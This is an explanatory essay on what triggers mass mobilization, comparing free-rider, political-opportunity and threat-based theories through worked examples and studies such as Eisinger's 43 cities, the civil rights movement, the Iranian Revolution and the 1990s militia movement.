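# Threat and opportunity as triggers of mass mobilization

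## Why mass mobilization needs explaining

Mass mobilization means large numbers of people acting together in public for a shared political aim, as in marches, strikes or uprisings. Social scientists have disagreed about what triggers it since at least the 1960s. It is hard to explain because grievances are common but mass protest is rare. At any moment millions of people resent their pay, their rent, air pollution or their local officials, yet on most days almost none of them protest. Resentment may well be necessary for protest, but a theory based on resentment alone would predict far more protest than occurs.

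Some very large groups hardly act together, even though their members share an interest. The economist Mancur Olson (2008), in *collective action*, an economics dictionary entry, pointed to consumers, taxpayers, the poor and the unemployed, most of whom belong to no organization that works for their shared interest. His claim that the unemployed have organized nowhere is too strong. The sociologist Paul Almeida (2019), in *The Role of Threat in Collective Action*, cites mass protest by the unemployed in the United States, Britain and Chile during the 1930s, and a large movement of jobless workers in Argentina around 2000. A good theory therefore has to explain why most jobless people in most slumps don't act together, and why now and then a great many of them do.

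### The terms

A bus line can illustrate the terms used here. If the buses have run late for years and the riders resent it, the lateness is a *grievance*, a condition, old or new, that people resent. If the operator then announces that it will scrap the line in June, the riders face a *threat*, the prospect that a group will lose something it has, or suffer new harm, if it does not act. If the town instead elects a mayor who rides the bus and invites comments on the timetable, the election is an *opportunity*, a change that makes a group more likely to gain something if it acts. A punctual bus is a *collective good* because everyone at the stop enjoys it whether or not they helped to bring it about. If six hundred riders fill the square outside the town hall to demand one, that is mobilization, much smaller than a general strike but the same kind of event.

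Almeida usefully distinguishes grievances from threats, which writers often treat as the same thing. Late buses can annoy people for decades without leading them to mobilize. A threat gives them a reason to act now by making an old grievance worse or creating a new one. People also have to know that they share the grievance before they become a group with a complaint.

In *From Mobilization to Revolution*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1978) put threats and opportunities on a single scale from −1 (a group loses everything it cares about) through 0 (no change) to +1 (it gets everything it wants). He then multiplied each change by its probability, meaning the chance of a loss if the group does nothing or of a gain if it acts. A 50 percent chance of losing half of what the group values is a threat of size 0.25. Tilly expected more collective action the larger the product was in either direction,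 and he suspected that a threat produces more action than an opportunity of the same size.

Tilly used "mobilization" to mean the process by which a group gains collective control over the resources it needs for action, such as labor, money, weapons or votes. A union with a full strike fund is mobilized in this sense before anyone has walked out, whereas mass mobilization in the ordinary sense begins when the members walk out.

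### Olson's free-rider argument

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it together, even if they are all perfectly rational and would all gain from success. Many economists and political scientists had assumed that they would, much as one person acts on a private interest.

A county plans to build an incinerator in a hypothetical town of 10,000 residents. Each resident would lose $5,000 if the plan goes through, for example in home value, so the town would lose $50 million. The county board holds a hearing, and the board is more likely to drop the plan if more residents attend. One person's attendance raises the chance of stopping the plan by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. Attending costs that person $40 in babysitting, parking and lost time.

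Now follow one resident's reasoning. Stopping the incinerator is a collective good, since the board can't spare the homes of those who came and spoil the rest. If the plan dies, this resident keeps the $5,000 either way. So the evening doesn't buy $5,000. It buys a slightly better chance of keeping $5,000, and that is worth

0.0001 × $5,000 = $0.50.

A self-interested resident stays home, because attending costs $40 and brings them only 50 cents of benefit. Every other resident faces the same calculation, and if they all act on it, nobody attends and the town loses $50 million. Sending 10,000 people at $40 each would have cost $400,000. Each additional person in the room would have been worth $5,000 to the residents taken together, but nearly all of that benefit would have gone to other people.

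*Free riding* means sharing in a collective good while leaving the burden of winning it to others. It requires no malice, and Olson stressed that the result holds even when a group is unanimous about what it wants and how to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the everyday example of air pollution, where one person's cutting back makes too little difference for anyone, including that person, to notice. In game theory, this is a many-person prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if everyone had contributed.

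When thousands might attend, one resident who stays home doesn't change anyone else's plans, so the thought "If I stay home, so will everybody else" isn't a good reason to go. Olson compared this to a market, where farmers would all like a higher price for wheat, but a single farmer who grows less to raise it just sells less wheat at the same price. He added that the size of the group matters. In a group of ten equal members, each gets a tenth of whatever good any one of them does and the others notice a shirker, while in a group of a million the share is a millionth and nobody notices. Small groups can therefore often manage some voluntary action, though usually less than would be best for them.

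Another reply is that people have feelings about their town and don't treat attending a hearing as an investment. Olson answered that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions, even though states can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and provide law and order that nearly everyone wants. This is a strong argument about paying for something year after year. It seems weaker for a single evening, because a tax system needs money from nearly everyone indefinitely, while a protest can manage with a fraction of the town for a few hours. Olson was writing mainly about organizations with an economic purpose and thought the theory not particularly useful for religious or philanthropic ones, and protest movements can resemble either kind.

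Olson explained how large groups manage to act, apart from outright coercion, by pointing to *selective incentives*, which are rewards or penalties that each person receives depending on whether they helped. For example, a union may make membership a condition of the job, a medical association may reserve its journal and insurance for members, and neighbors may remember who stayed home.

People have sometimes given up far more than $40 for a shared benefit. In August 1765, Tilly recounts, crowds in the English county of Suffolk spent a week tearing down workhouses. They wanted the parishes to keep paying relief to poor people in their own homes. Soldiers came, and several people died. Every poor villager in the district stood to benefit from the old system, including those who had stayed away. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that Olson's claim came to be known as the "zero contribution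 thesis". If it means that nobody in a large group will ever contribute, the Suffolk case disproves it. The claim is more useful as a baseline. A shared interest alone gives each person very little reason to turn out, so when thousands do, something else must be motivating them.

### From worsening conditions to resources and politics

The leading theories of the 1960s looked for the cause of mass mobilization in people's state of mind. James Davies proposed in 1962 that rebellion is most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp decline. In his account, people come to expect that life will keep getting better, and they revolt because of the gap between those expectations and their worsening conditions. The theory is called the *J-curve* because conditions plotted over time look roughly like an upside-down J.

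Ted Robert Gurr's *Why Men Rebel* (1970) centered on this gap and called it *relative deprivation*. His retrospective, *Why Men Rebel Redux* (Gurr 2011), again defines it as a perceived discrepancy between the goods and conditions of life to which people believe they are entitled and those they think they can get and keep. By this measure, a graduate who expected a profession and drives a taxi may be worse off than a farm laborer who earns less and never expected more. The gap produces frustration, which produces anger. Gurr thought anger was only part of the explanation, so he also asked whether people believed that protest was justified and useful, and how their organization compared with the government's power to repress them. The idea is attractive because it can explain why the poorest people are often not the ones who rebel.

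According to the sociologist Andrew Walder (2009), in *Political Sociology and Social Movements*, Tilly and several collaborators tested deprivation theory against historical records and found that it failed to predict rates of collective violence or protest. John McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, cited further studies that found little or no link between deprivation, whether measured objectively or as people felt it, and people's willingness to take part.

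Tilly complained that most analysts using the J-curve started from a revolution, searched backward for a recent setback, and then searched further back for an earlier improvement, not necessarily in the same thing. Such a search nearly always succeeds, and would presumably succeed for many countries that had no revolution.

Tilly objected mainly to Davies's claim that people mobilize and strike out almost as soon as conditions worsen. He replied that only highly mobilized groups respond that quickly, because they have already pooled the money, labor and loyalty that action requires. A slump may hurt a member of a strong union and a casual laborer equally, but only the union member has an organization ready to act on the complaint. Tilly added that rebels respond to another group's particular claim on what the rebels regard as theirs by right, such as a tax collector's claim on the family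 cow, rather than to deprivation in general.

Tilly left open whether the pattern Davies described was real, but suggested a different cause in case it was. In good years a government makes commitments to more and more groups. When resources shrink, it has to break some of those commitments or take more from others to keep them, and either course gives particular people something definite to defend. Everyone's expectations may well be disappointed at the time, but on this account people mobilize because of the broken commitments or the new demands.

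By the late 1970s the field was moving away from discontent as an explanation altogether. McCarthy and Zald were willing to assume, quoting an earlier textbook, that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to supply a movement with support, provided that it has effective organization and powerful backers. If discontent is always plentiful, it can't explain why protest comes in one year and not the next. They took up Olson's challenge and asked who supplies the money and labor, and what makes joining easier. One of their examples was the campaign for Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. The elderly had medical bills long before anyone organized them, and a lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, a union federation, did so only after the Medicare bill had reached Congress. Other scholars turned to the political setting, including how harshly a government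 represses protest and whether it has lost the support of its own elites.

Walder argues that the turn changed the question from why movements have the goals they do to how they grow, and left the origins of people's motives out of the theory. McCarthy and Zald had themselves called their theory partial. Gurr eventually accepted Tilly's contention that organization is the immediate source of political action, but complained that Tilly never properly examined how grievances shape mobilization. The complaint has some merit, because treating discontent as constant is reasonable for a chronic problem such as late buses, but much less so for the week in which the operator announces that the line will close.

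### Three views and where they part

These arguments led to three views of what triggers mass protest. The incinerator calculation, in which a resident weighs the chance of success, what is at stake and the burden of taking part, helps distinguish them.

Scholars who stress opportunity argue that people act when an opening makes success more likely, for instance when a board is split and one wavering member holds the deciding vote. Those who stress loss argue that people act when they are about to lose something they have, and that this prospect moves them more than an equal gain would. A third group focuses on how hard it is to take part and on selective incentives, the rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person takes part. These scholars hold that threats mobilize only groups with organizational infrastructure, meaning the associations, networks, leaders and experience that a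 group already has when a threat or opportunity arises. For example, a church that runs a minibus to a hearing makes it easier for its members to attend, and they will notice who doesn't come.

In this example, neither the chance nor the stake easily explains why someone would attend. One person's attendance would be worth $40 only if it raised the odds by 0.8 percentage points instead of 0.01, or if the loss were $400,000 instead of $5,000. Even if dread of losing made the $5,000 count double, attending would be worth only $1. The calculation therefore initially favors organization as the explanation. Evidence is needed to show whether people decide about protest in anything like this way, and the views disagree on three points that can be tested.

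One question is whether losses motivate people more than gains do. The argument that loss triggers mobilization depends heavily on this being true, but the argument for opportunity does not require it, since people may turn out for whichever goal looks achievable.

Scholars also disagree about whether an acute threat, one that is severe, close in time and aimed at an identifiable group, can overcome free riding. If loss triggers mobilization, such a threat should overcome free riding at least sometimes, even among people with little organization. Scholars who emphasize organization doubt this. Tilly's view was somewhere in between. He thought free riding was the smallest problem for people who pool what they have to fight off an attack, and the largest for those who must save up for a struggle that may never come.

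The last disagreement is over gradual harm, which builds up in steps too small for people to notice as events. A county has to announce an incinerator and schedule a hearing, but residents get no such notice that the air will be 1 percent dirtier next year. If people mobilize only when a loss is sudden and obvious, they may never mobilize against gradual harm. If they mobilize in response to political opportunity, they can do so late, once the politics shift in their favor. If organization is the deciding factor, much depends on whether a group already exists to track the damage and tell everyone else.

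## The view that people mobilize when openings appear

When people protest over a grievance that has lasted for decades, scholars who stress opportunity attribute the timing to a political change, such as a new government, a dispute among elites or a police force that has stopped making arrests. Such an opening should raise the chance that protest succeeds and reduce the harm each protester can expect. As news of the change spreads, some aggrieved people who had stayed home join the protests.

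In the incinerator hearing example, one resident's attendance was worth 50 cents and cost $40. If the county board is split, each extra person might count ten times as much, which raises the value of attending to $5, still far below $40. A change in repression can matter far more. Suppose the sheriff arrests one in twenty attendees, and an arrest costs $2,000 in fines and lost wages. Attending then carries an expected arrest cost of 0.05 × $2,000 = $100, on top of the $40 for babysitting and parking. If a new sheriff cuts the risk to one in two hundred, the expected arrest cost falls to $10, and the total cost falls from $140 to $50.

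A purely selfish resident stays home under either sheriff. But someone who cares enough about the town to give up $60 for it would stay home under the old sheriff and turn out under the new one. Opportunity theorists therefore have to assume that some people will make sacrifices for a collective good. They mainly explain when such people act.

They have also drawn up lists of what counts as an opening. The sociologist Doug McAdam proposed four dimensions in 1996, which Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, reproduce in order to criticize them:

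- how open official politics is to newcomers
- how stable the alliances among elites are
- whether the group has allies within the elite
- how able and how inclined the state is to repress

In *Power in Movement*, the political scientist Sidney Tarrow attributes the rise and fall of movements to changes in opportunities and constraints, along with state strategy, new media and the spread of protest between countries. He lists five kinds of opportunity instead of the usual four because he separates shifting alignments, as when a party starts courting a new bloc of voters, from open conflict within the elite.

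### Protest in 43 American cities

Scholars usually trace the idea to the political scientist Peter Eisinger's *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (1972), published in its final form in 1973. Eisinger asked whether protest is most common where city government shuts people out or where it has begun to let them in. He proposed that protest peaks in cities between the two extremes, rather than in the most closed cities, as it would if protest were simply frustration. In a very closed city protest is dangerous and useless, and in a very open one people can get what they want without it. In between, people have seen that the government can give way, but they find it too slow.

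Eisinger drew a random sample of cities with between 100,000 and one million residents and kept the 43 whose newspapers he could get on microfilm. His assistants read every issue from May to October 1968 and noted each march, picket, sit-in or similar action aimed at local government. He left out campus and antiwar protests, as well as riots, although Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, describe his work as a study of riots. He counted 120 protests in all, with none in five of the cities and a high of eleven in Milwaukee.

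Some signs of openness went with more protest. Three or more protests took place in 11 of the 17 cities with elected mayors, who have to please voters, and in 8 of the 26 with city managers, who answer to the council that hired them. Black residents protested more often where their share of council seats was closer to their share of the population. But signs of closure went with more protest too. Protest was more common in cities where managers, proprietors and officials made up a small part of the workforce, which Eisinger took to mean that few people had the skills and status that bring influence. When he ordered the cities by how open their form of government was, those with the most protest fell in the middle. They had a mayor but elected their council members citywide.

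Eisinger concluded that protest peaks in systems that are partly open and partly closed. According to Ramos (2008), Tilly also thought that easy access reduces contention and heavy repression prevents it. Eisinger added that people keep protesting only where it sometimes works. In his sample, officials met or spoke with the protesters in 58 percent of cases and made concessions in 15 percent.

The evidence for the curve is fairly weak. Form of government accounted for only 12 percent of the variation in protest between cities, and a city's size predicted its protests better than any political measure did. Eisinger didn't fit a curve to the data; he inferred one from the mixture of signs of openness and closure. Some of those signs could be interpreted either way. He included the crime rate as a sign of social disorganization, which should make organizing harder, but when he found that higher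 crime was associated with more protest, he interpreted it as a sign of impotent government. Data from a single summer also can't show whether any of these cities was becoming more open.

### The civil rights movement

McAdam's 1982 book on black protest in the United States, *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency*, followed one movement over four decades, so it could examine change directly. In Meyer and Minkoff's summary, his account begins with the collapse of the cotton economy. Black Southerners migrated, voted in growing numbers and shifted toward the Democratic Party, which gave politicians a reason to court them. The United States became a world power, and the federal government took a number of favorable actions. By the 1950s, a decline in lynchings had made it safer for black Americans to organize, and at least some parts of the government would listen to them.

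The American civil rights movement is probably the best case for the opportunity view. It peaked between 1961 and 1965, after decades in which the danger had fallen and black votes had come to matter more. If suffering alone made people mobilize, the movement should have peaked earlier, when lynching was common.

In McAdam's model, a group needs an opening, its own organization, and what he called *cognitive liberation* to mobilize. Cognitive liberation is roughly the shared belief that the group's situation is unjust and that acting together can change it. His account therefore overlaps with the organizational view, and the civil rights movement alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

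Meyer and Minkoff tried to separate the parts statistically. For each year from 1955 to 1985, they counted civil rights protests and newly founded black advocacy organizations, and recorded the budget of the federal Commission on Civil Rights. They then compared two models of how openings work. In the "structural" model, activists are always trying, and they get further when institutions actually change. For this model they used measures from the same year, such as black voter registration, civil rights funding, the size of the Democratic majority in the House and whether the president was a Democrat. In the "signal" model, activists watch for encouragement and respond to it. Here they used mostly the previous year's values of things activists could easily see, including the number of black members of Congress, Supreme Court rulings and press coverage, along with the current year's State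 of the Union address.

In the structural model, the protest rate was 76 percent higher under a Democratic president, although that estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Higher civil rights funding was associated with less protest. In the signal model, a larger Democratic majority in the House led to more protest the next year, while each additional black member of Congress cut the rate by 15 percent. Meyer and Minkoff concluded that allies in power encourage protest and that a movement's own gains reduce it, perhaps because activists who can work through institutions have less need to protest. This conclusion is consistent with Eisinger's curve and contradicts the simpler idea that more openness always means more protest.

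These numbers should be read with some caution, since the signal model has nine predictors and only 31 years of data. The number of black members of Congress rose from 3 to 21 over the period. If each additional member reduced protest by 15 percent, that rise alone would have cut it by about 95 percent. It seems more likely that the variable partly reflects other changes between the 1960s and the 1980s.

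A better-supported conclusion is that an opening for one purpose may not be an opening for another. Activists founded fewer organizations in years when the president's address mentioned civil rights, though there was some evidence that they protested more. Meyer had earlier found that American antinuclear activists reached their widest audiences when government policy looked most hostile and the official routes to influence looked closed. They were likely to draw large crowds when they had almost no chance of getting the policy they wanted, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that explains turnout by the prospect of success.

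### The charge that the concept stretches

By the late 1990s scholars had applied the word "opportunity" to many different things. Goodwin and Jasper argued that this left the theory with a dilemma. If an opportunity is anything that helps people act together, then movements need opportunities by definition. If it means only the items on a short list such as McAdam's, the theory fails to explain many actual movements. Contributors to the volume in which McAdam proposed his four dimensions added others, including the legitimacy of the state, the international environment and the government's ability to carry out policy. Goodwin and Jasper's most extreme example was a study of the American movement against President Reagan's policy in Central America, which counted Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity even though it was close to being the movement's grievance.

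They also complained that the same condition can help or hinder a movement. A powerful ally may bring a movement money and then tame it. State violence may frighten people off the streets or, as happened for a time in parts of Central America, drive more of them into opposition. And some movements arise when openings are closing. McAdam himself had conceded this about the gay rights movement, which took off after the Stonewall riot in New York in June 1969, soon after Richard Nixon's election ended a long period of liberal dominance in presidential politics.

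In *Paradigm Warriors*, Tarrow (1999) replied that the critics had attacked a caricature, because his account had always combined opportunities with familiar forms of protest, social networks and shared understandings. He added that explanations based on culture and identity have trouble accounting for when people mobilize. Indigenous people in the Mexican state of Chiapas had long endured intrusive markets and assaults on their culture before some of them rebelled in 1994. Explaining why they rebelled that year requires looking at recent changes in Mexican politics, including the new free trade agreement with the United States and Canada. In *Wise Quacks*, Tilly (1999) granted that the field's explanations were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, but thought that Goodwin and Jasper's remedies would make matters worse.

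Tarrow's reply addresses the idea that openings are sufficient by themselves. It does less to address the stretching of the concept, and he acknowledged that an analyst who defines opportunity broadly enough can find one after the fact for any rebellion. A better answer is to choose measures first and then test whether they track protest in both good years and bad. Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003), in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, did this for fifty years of black protest, partly in response to the complaint that the theory was ad hoc. They reported that divided government created expanding opportunities, which supports the claim that conflict among elites matters. But Meyer and Minkoff, who measured political uncertainty by turnover in Congress and closely fought elections, found no such effect on protest. The theory makes testable predictions, but the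 results depend a good deal on which measure of an opening the researcher picks.

### Fifty cases

Goodwin and Jasper later edited *Contention in Context*, a volume that checked the theory against a wide range of movements. Its appendix, *Fifty Cases of Political Contention*, covers cases from peasant revolts in revolutionary France to the Taliban in the 1990s. For each case, an analyst judged whether any of four kinds of opening had clearly mattered.

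| Kind of opening | Cases in which it mattered (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Elite divisions | 24 |
| Elite allies | 24 |
| Increasing access to politics | 8 |
| Declining repression | 7 |

In 19 of the fifty cases, none of the four factors mattered. The figure for repression is the most surprising, since expecting protest to be less dangerous ought to be among the strongest reasons to protest. Ten of the cases are noted as having intense, increasing or feared repression.

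This is good evidence that movements don't need an opening of these kinds. It is much weaker evidence on whether openings make protest more likely, because every case on the list is a movement that formed. Testing that would also require checking how often openings occurred in quiet years and for groups that never mobilized. The list also includes Alcoholics Anonymous and hip-hop, which few would expect to depend on a split in the ruling party. Without the four purely cultural movements, 15 of 46 cases still show no opening.

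Analysts found no opening in 14 of the 24 cases from mainly democratic settings, compared with 5 of the 26 from mainly undemocratic ones. This may be because people who can already protest legally have less need to wait for an opening. Goodwin and Jasper had similarly argued in 1999 that the theory works best for excluded groups that face regular repression and have clear grievances, such as black Southerners in the 1950s.

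The judgments are also unreliable. The analyst who coded gay liberation in the late 1960s and early 1970s found all four kinds of opening, though McAdam thought the movement had arisen while opportunities were contracting. Jasper found no openings when he coded the Central America peace movement, where the earlier study had found several. If careful scholars disagree this much about the same movement, the concept is still too loosely defined, which weakens the critics' tally as well as the theory.

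### Iran and the opening that people thought they saw

One of the five undemocratic cases with no opening is the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79, which the sociologist Charles Kurzman coded. In 1978 the shah's government looked strong. The United States fully backed him, his army was intact and his secret police were as brutal as ever, according to Endeavors, a magazine of the University of North Carolina, where Kurzman taught. According to Kurzman, a hundred days before the monarchy fell, the CIA predicted that it would remain stable, and even many of the revolutionaries doubted that they could oust the shah.

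Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, argued that people in a revolution act largely on their guesses about what others will do. Many people have a *threshold*, the number of others who must be taking part before they will join. Someone who would never march with a hundred others may march with a million, partly because the police can't arrest a million people. If Iranians came to believe that huge crowds would turn out, that belief gave them an opening even though the army had not weakened. Some of Kurzman's evidence comes from Iranians he approached in Istanbul from 1989 on, after Iran had refused him a visa. These importers and tourists were not a cross-section of the country, and people who remember a revolution a decade later may well overstate how sure they were that others would turn out.

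A defender of the structural version can point out that McAdam's list includes a state's inclination to repress as well as its capacity, and that an intact army shows only capacity. This argument is difficult to make because the secret police evidently had both the capacity and the inclination.

The more common reply is that opportunity was always partly a matter of perception. Tarrow defined it as those features of the political environment that affect people's expectations of success or failure, and Almeida states that people must perceive an opportunity before it can motivate them. This lets the theory account for Iran again, but if the only evidence that people perceived an opening is that they protested, the explanation is again circular, much as Goodwin and Jasper feared. A fair test would need to record expectations beforehand, for instance by asking Iranians in the summer of 1978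 how many of their neighbors they expected to see at the next march. But if Kurzman is right that such expectations can change quickly and without warning, the answers might have been out of date within weeks.

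## The view that people mobilize when losses loom

The Women's March of January 2017 is hard to explain as a response to political opportunity. The marchers' side had just lost an election, and their opponents held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Yet Almeida describes the marches as the largest simultaneous mobilization in American history. The organizers began their mission statement by citing a threat to people's rights, health and safety.

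Scholars who stress loss think that a great deal of protest begins this way, with people trying to keep what they have.

### Tilly's three reasons

Tilly's 1978 model multiplies each expected change by its probability. At first it treats threats and opportunities alike, with collective action rising at a slightly increasing rate as the product grows in either direction. Tilly then gave three reasons for suspecting that action rises more steeply with threat than with opportunity.

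One explanation for why people mobilize when losses loom is that resisting losses is easier to organize than seeking gains. European peasants could use their existing village networks and shared understandings to chase out a tax collector. Sending a delegation to the capital to ask for a lower tax was much harder, because villages had no routine for it.

Tilly also thought that people inflate the value of what they hold when someone tries to take it. Losing common land, for example, matters more to villagers than gaining the same amount would.

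Tilly's remaining reason is that threats generalize more readily than opportunities. Suppose a landlord fences off a fifth of what a village values, a certain loss of 0.2. If the villagers see a 50 percent chance that he will come back for another two fifths, the threat doubles to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Tilly doubted that people extrapolate from good news in the same way. A village that wins one concession is less likely to conclude that it can now win everything else.

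One of these reasons can be right even if another is wrong. The argument about routines concerns how hard it is to act, so it would hold even if people valued gains and losses equally. But it would fail for people with no established routines, such as tenants scattered across a city who have never met. Tilly built a similar limit into the model. As threat grows, action levels off at the maximum the group's resources allow, well before the group faces annihilation, and beyond that point a worse threat brings no more protest.

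Tilly called all of this a set of hypotheses, and he supported it with examples rather than measurements. The model also assumes, for convenience, that a group projects recent trends forward, so a group that has suffered more attacks lately expects still more. Tilly knew that real opponents bluff and misread each other, but he set those complications aside.

If he was right about the asymmetry, established groups should fight hard against newcomers, since a newcomer's gain often threatens someone else. He thought this made every political system deeply conservative. In one of his examples, officials at the University of California at Berkeley in 1965 reacted very differently to two equally obscene events, a fraternity's contest and a rally by free speech activists. A faculty member furious about the rally told the sociologist Max Heirich that the fraternity boys were blowing off steam and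 would go back to being respectable, while the activists wanted to tear down society. The faculty member apparently saw the obscenity at the rally as a sign of much larger losses to come.

### Prospect theory and the weight of a loss

Psychologists soon gave Tilly's point about overvaluing possessions a more exact form. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) refined a theory of risky choice they had first published in 1979. In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a *reference point*, often what they have now, rather than by how well off it would leave them overall. They also weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, a tendency called *loss aversion*. The *loss-aversion coefficient* is the number by which a loss must be multiplied to make it comparable with a gain. A coefficient of 1 means the two count equally.

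Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students make a long series of choices between amounts of money and gambles, and estimated a median loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25. In one test they asked how large a prize would make a coin toss acceptable if losing it cost $100. The median answer was $202.

This influential estimate came from only 25 students, but later work has mostly supported it. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Loss aversion may not extend to small sums, however. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalog of replications, cites five studies with 2,001 participants in which Zeif and Yechiam found none. This exception might matter when the threat is a higher bus fare, but it matters little when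 people could lose their homes.

To see what loss aversion could do to protest, imagine two villages that each decide as a body whether to march. In the first, a landlord plans to take common land worth $1,000 to each household, and a march would raise the chance of keeping it by 50 percentage points. In the second, a march would raise by 50 points the chance of winning new common land worth $1,000 to each household. Marching costs a household $400 in lost wages and fines in either place. If households weigh gains and losses equally, both villages march, because the expected benefit in each is

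0.5 × $1,000 = $500,

which is more than $400.

Multiplying every loss by 2.25, and leaving out the theory's smaller adjustments, makes protecting the old land worth 2.25 × $500 = $1,125. The wages and fines are losses too, so they count as 2.25 × $400 = $900. The first village still marches. The second stays home because the $900 outweighs a gain that still counts as only $500. With the average coefficient from Brown and colleagues, the wages and fines count as $782 and the result is the same. The coefficient would have to fall below 1.25 before the second village marched again.

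Loss aversion made the second village less willing to march for new land, but it didn't make the first more willing to defend the land it had, because it magnified the burden of marching as much as the benefit. By this reasoning, loss aversion helps explain why defensive protest should be more common than protest for new gains, but it is less able to explain why defensive protest happens at all. A defender of the loss view could reply that people may not experience protesting as a loss. That seems plausible when protesting means an afternoon with neighbors, but much less so when it means a beating or a night in jail.

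Under prospect theory, threats also have a more direct effect, because people who face a sure loss will often gamble to escape it. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people find a certain loss of $100 about as bad as a 64 percent chance of losing $200. Suppose a household will certainly lose $100 if it does nothing. If it marches, it has a 40 percent chance of losing nothing and a 60 percent chance of losing $200, which is the original loss plus a fine. The expected loss from marching is higher, at $120, yet the typical subject would choose it. Subjects were more cautious with gains. They valued a sure $100 about as much as a 71 percent chance of $200, so they would take the sure $100 over an even chance of $200.

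This could help explain why ordinarily cautious people take frightening risks when they are cornered, but it applies only when the loss looks likely. When the chance of losing was 10 percent or less, 80 percent of the students' choices were cautious. A remote threat might therefore be more likely to make people buy insurance or move away than defy the police.

Prospect theory and Tilly's model differ on very large threats. Tilly drew collective action as rising at an increasing rate as the threat grows, whereas in the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted, a loss twice as large feels only about 1.8 times as bad. Loss aversion also does little to reduce free riding, as the incinerator example showed. Separate evidence is needed to show that loss aversion carries over from coin tosses to political action. *The Mobilizing Power of Grievances* (Bergstrand 2014) reports one such experiment,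 in which people said they were more willing to engage in activism over a loss than over a missed gain.

### When daily routines break down

Writing in the journal Mobilization (1998), the sociologists David Snow, Daniel Cress, Liam Downey and Andrew Jones used prospect theory to revive an older idea, that movements form when the social order breaks down. They narrowed it to the breakdown of the *quotidian*, meaning the everyday routines and expectations that people take for granted. In their account, people start to mobilize when something disrupts those routines or threatens to. They described four kinds of disruption:

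- an accident that throws a community's way of life into doubt, such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979
- an intrusion into places that people regard as private or under their own control, for example a plan to put a prison at the end of a residential street
- a change in how people get by, as when there is no longer enough work or housing for those who need it
- a sharp change in social control, for instance when a prison suddenly tightens its rules or stops enforcing them

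The account explains fairly well why people can put up with a bad situation for decades and then revolt over something that looks smaller. Riders of a bus that always runs late adapt by leaving home twenty minutes early. In prospect theory's terms, the late bus has become their reference point, so they no longer experience it as a loss. Cancelling the line would be a loss, because it would take away a service they had counted on, and they couldn't make up for it by leaving earlier.

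This view also has a practical advantage over Gurr's relative deprivation, because researchers can date a plant closing or a nuclear accident without guessing at the mood of a whole population.

But many disruptions don't lead to protest. A divorce upends someone's routines as thoroughly as a plant closing does, but people don't protest over it. People have to share the disruption, and they usually need someone to blame. Almeida says of threats in general that activists have to define the harm and say convincingly who is responsible before people can mobilize. Snow and his colleagues counted threatened disruptions as well as actual ones, which is reasonable but makes the category much larger.

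### Four kinds of threat

By the 1990s, opportunity theorists had a standard list of openings, but theorists who emphasized loss had no comparable list of threats. Almeida tried to supply one by sorting the threats in existing studies into four broad kinds.

The most common threats are economic. Protests against privatization and free-market reforms in the 2000s included the largest street marches on record in several Central American countries. Salvadorans marched against the privatization of health care, for example, and Panamanians against changes to social security. In the 2010s, the largest demonstrations in Greece, Portugal and Spain were reactions to government austerity. These cases fit the loss view well because people already have a public service and the government proposes to remove it on a known date.

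A second kind of threat is damage to people's health or their environment. Indigenous communities from Guatemala to the Philippines have fought mines on their ancestral land, and towns in many countries have organized against waste dumps, incinerators and contaminated water. Almeida also puts the climate movement in this category, including a September 2014 march in New York that drew up to 400,000 people.

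Rights can also erode, and a stolen election is perhaps the clearest case because it takes the same right from much of the country on the same day. After the Honduran army removed the elected president, Manuel Zelaya, in 2009, opponents of the coup held the largest demonstrations in the country's history, reportedly drawing up to 400,000 people. Repeated fraud can lead people to support armed revolt. El Salvador's military regime held four fraudulent national elections in a row between 1972 and 1978. Voters first responded with huge nonviolent protests, but many supporters of the center-left parties eventually backed armed revolutionaries.

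State repression is the most awkward item on the list because it can provoke protest but also, as Almeida acknowledges, frighten people into staying home. Police killings of black Americans led activists to launch Black Lives Matter, and state violence in Libya and Syria in 2011 pushed nonviolent movements toward armed struggle. Opportunity theorists count a decline in repression as a trigger for protest, while threat theorists count a rise, so someone who accepts both lists can explain protest after any change in repression. To make a prediction, a theory would have to specify how severe the repression must be, and against whom, before fear gives way to anger. Little is known about this, and Almeida names the severity and likelihood of repression as promising subjects for research.

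### Militias and the loss of factories and farms

Comparing places that lost more with places that lost less gives better evidence that threats cause protest than listing threats that preceded it, since a list can't show causation. Van Dyke and Soule (2002), in *Structural Social Change and the Mobilizing Effect of Threat*, made this comparison for the American patriot and militia movement of the 1990s. Its members accused the federal government of abusing its power, and some formed armed units.

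All 50 states had such groups, but some had many more than others. Van Dyke and Soule counted the groups in each state and used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce, to see which conditions went with higher numbers. Two kinds of economic loss, declines in manufacturing jobs and in family farms, helped explain the differences. They repeated the analysis for 300 counties and found support for the same conclusion.

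The finding is hard to explain by opportunity alone. A factory closure doesn't make Congress more receptive or divide the elite, and if anything it leaves people with less money to organize. The study also includes places where little mobilization occurred, which avoids a weakness in Goodwin and Jasper's tally of fifty movements.

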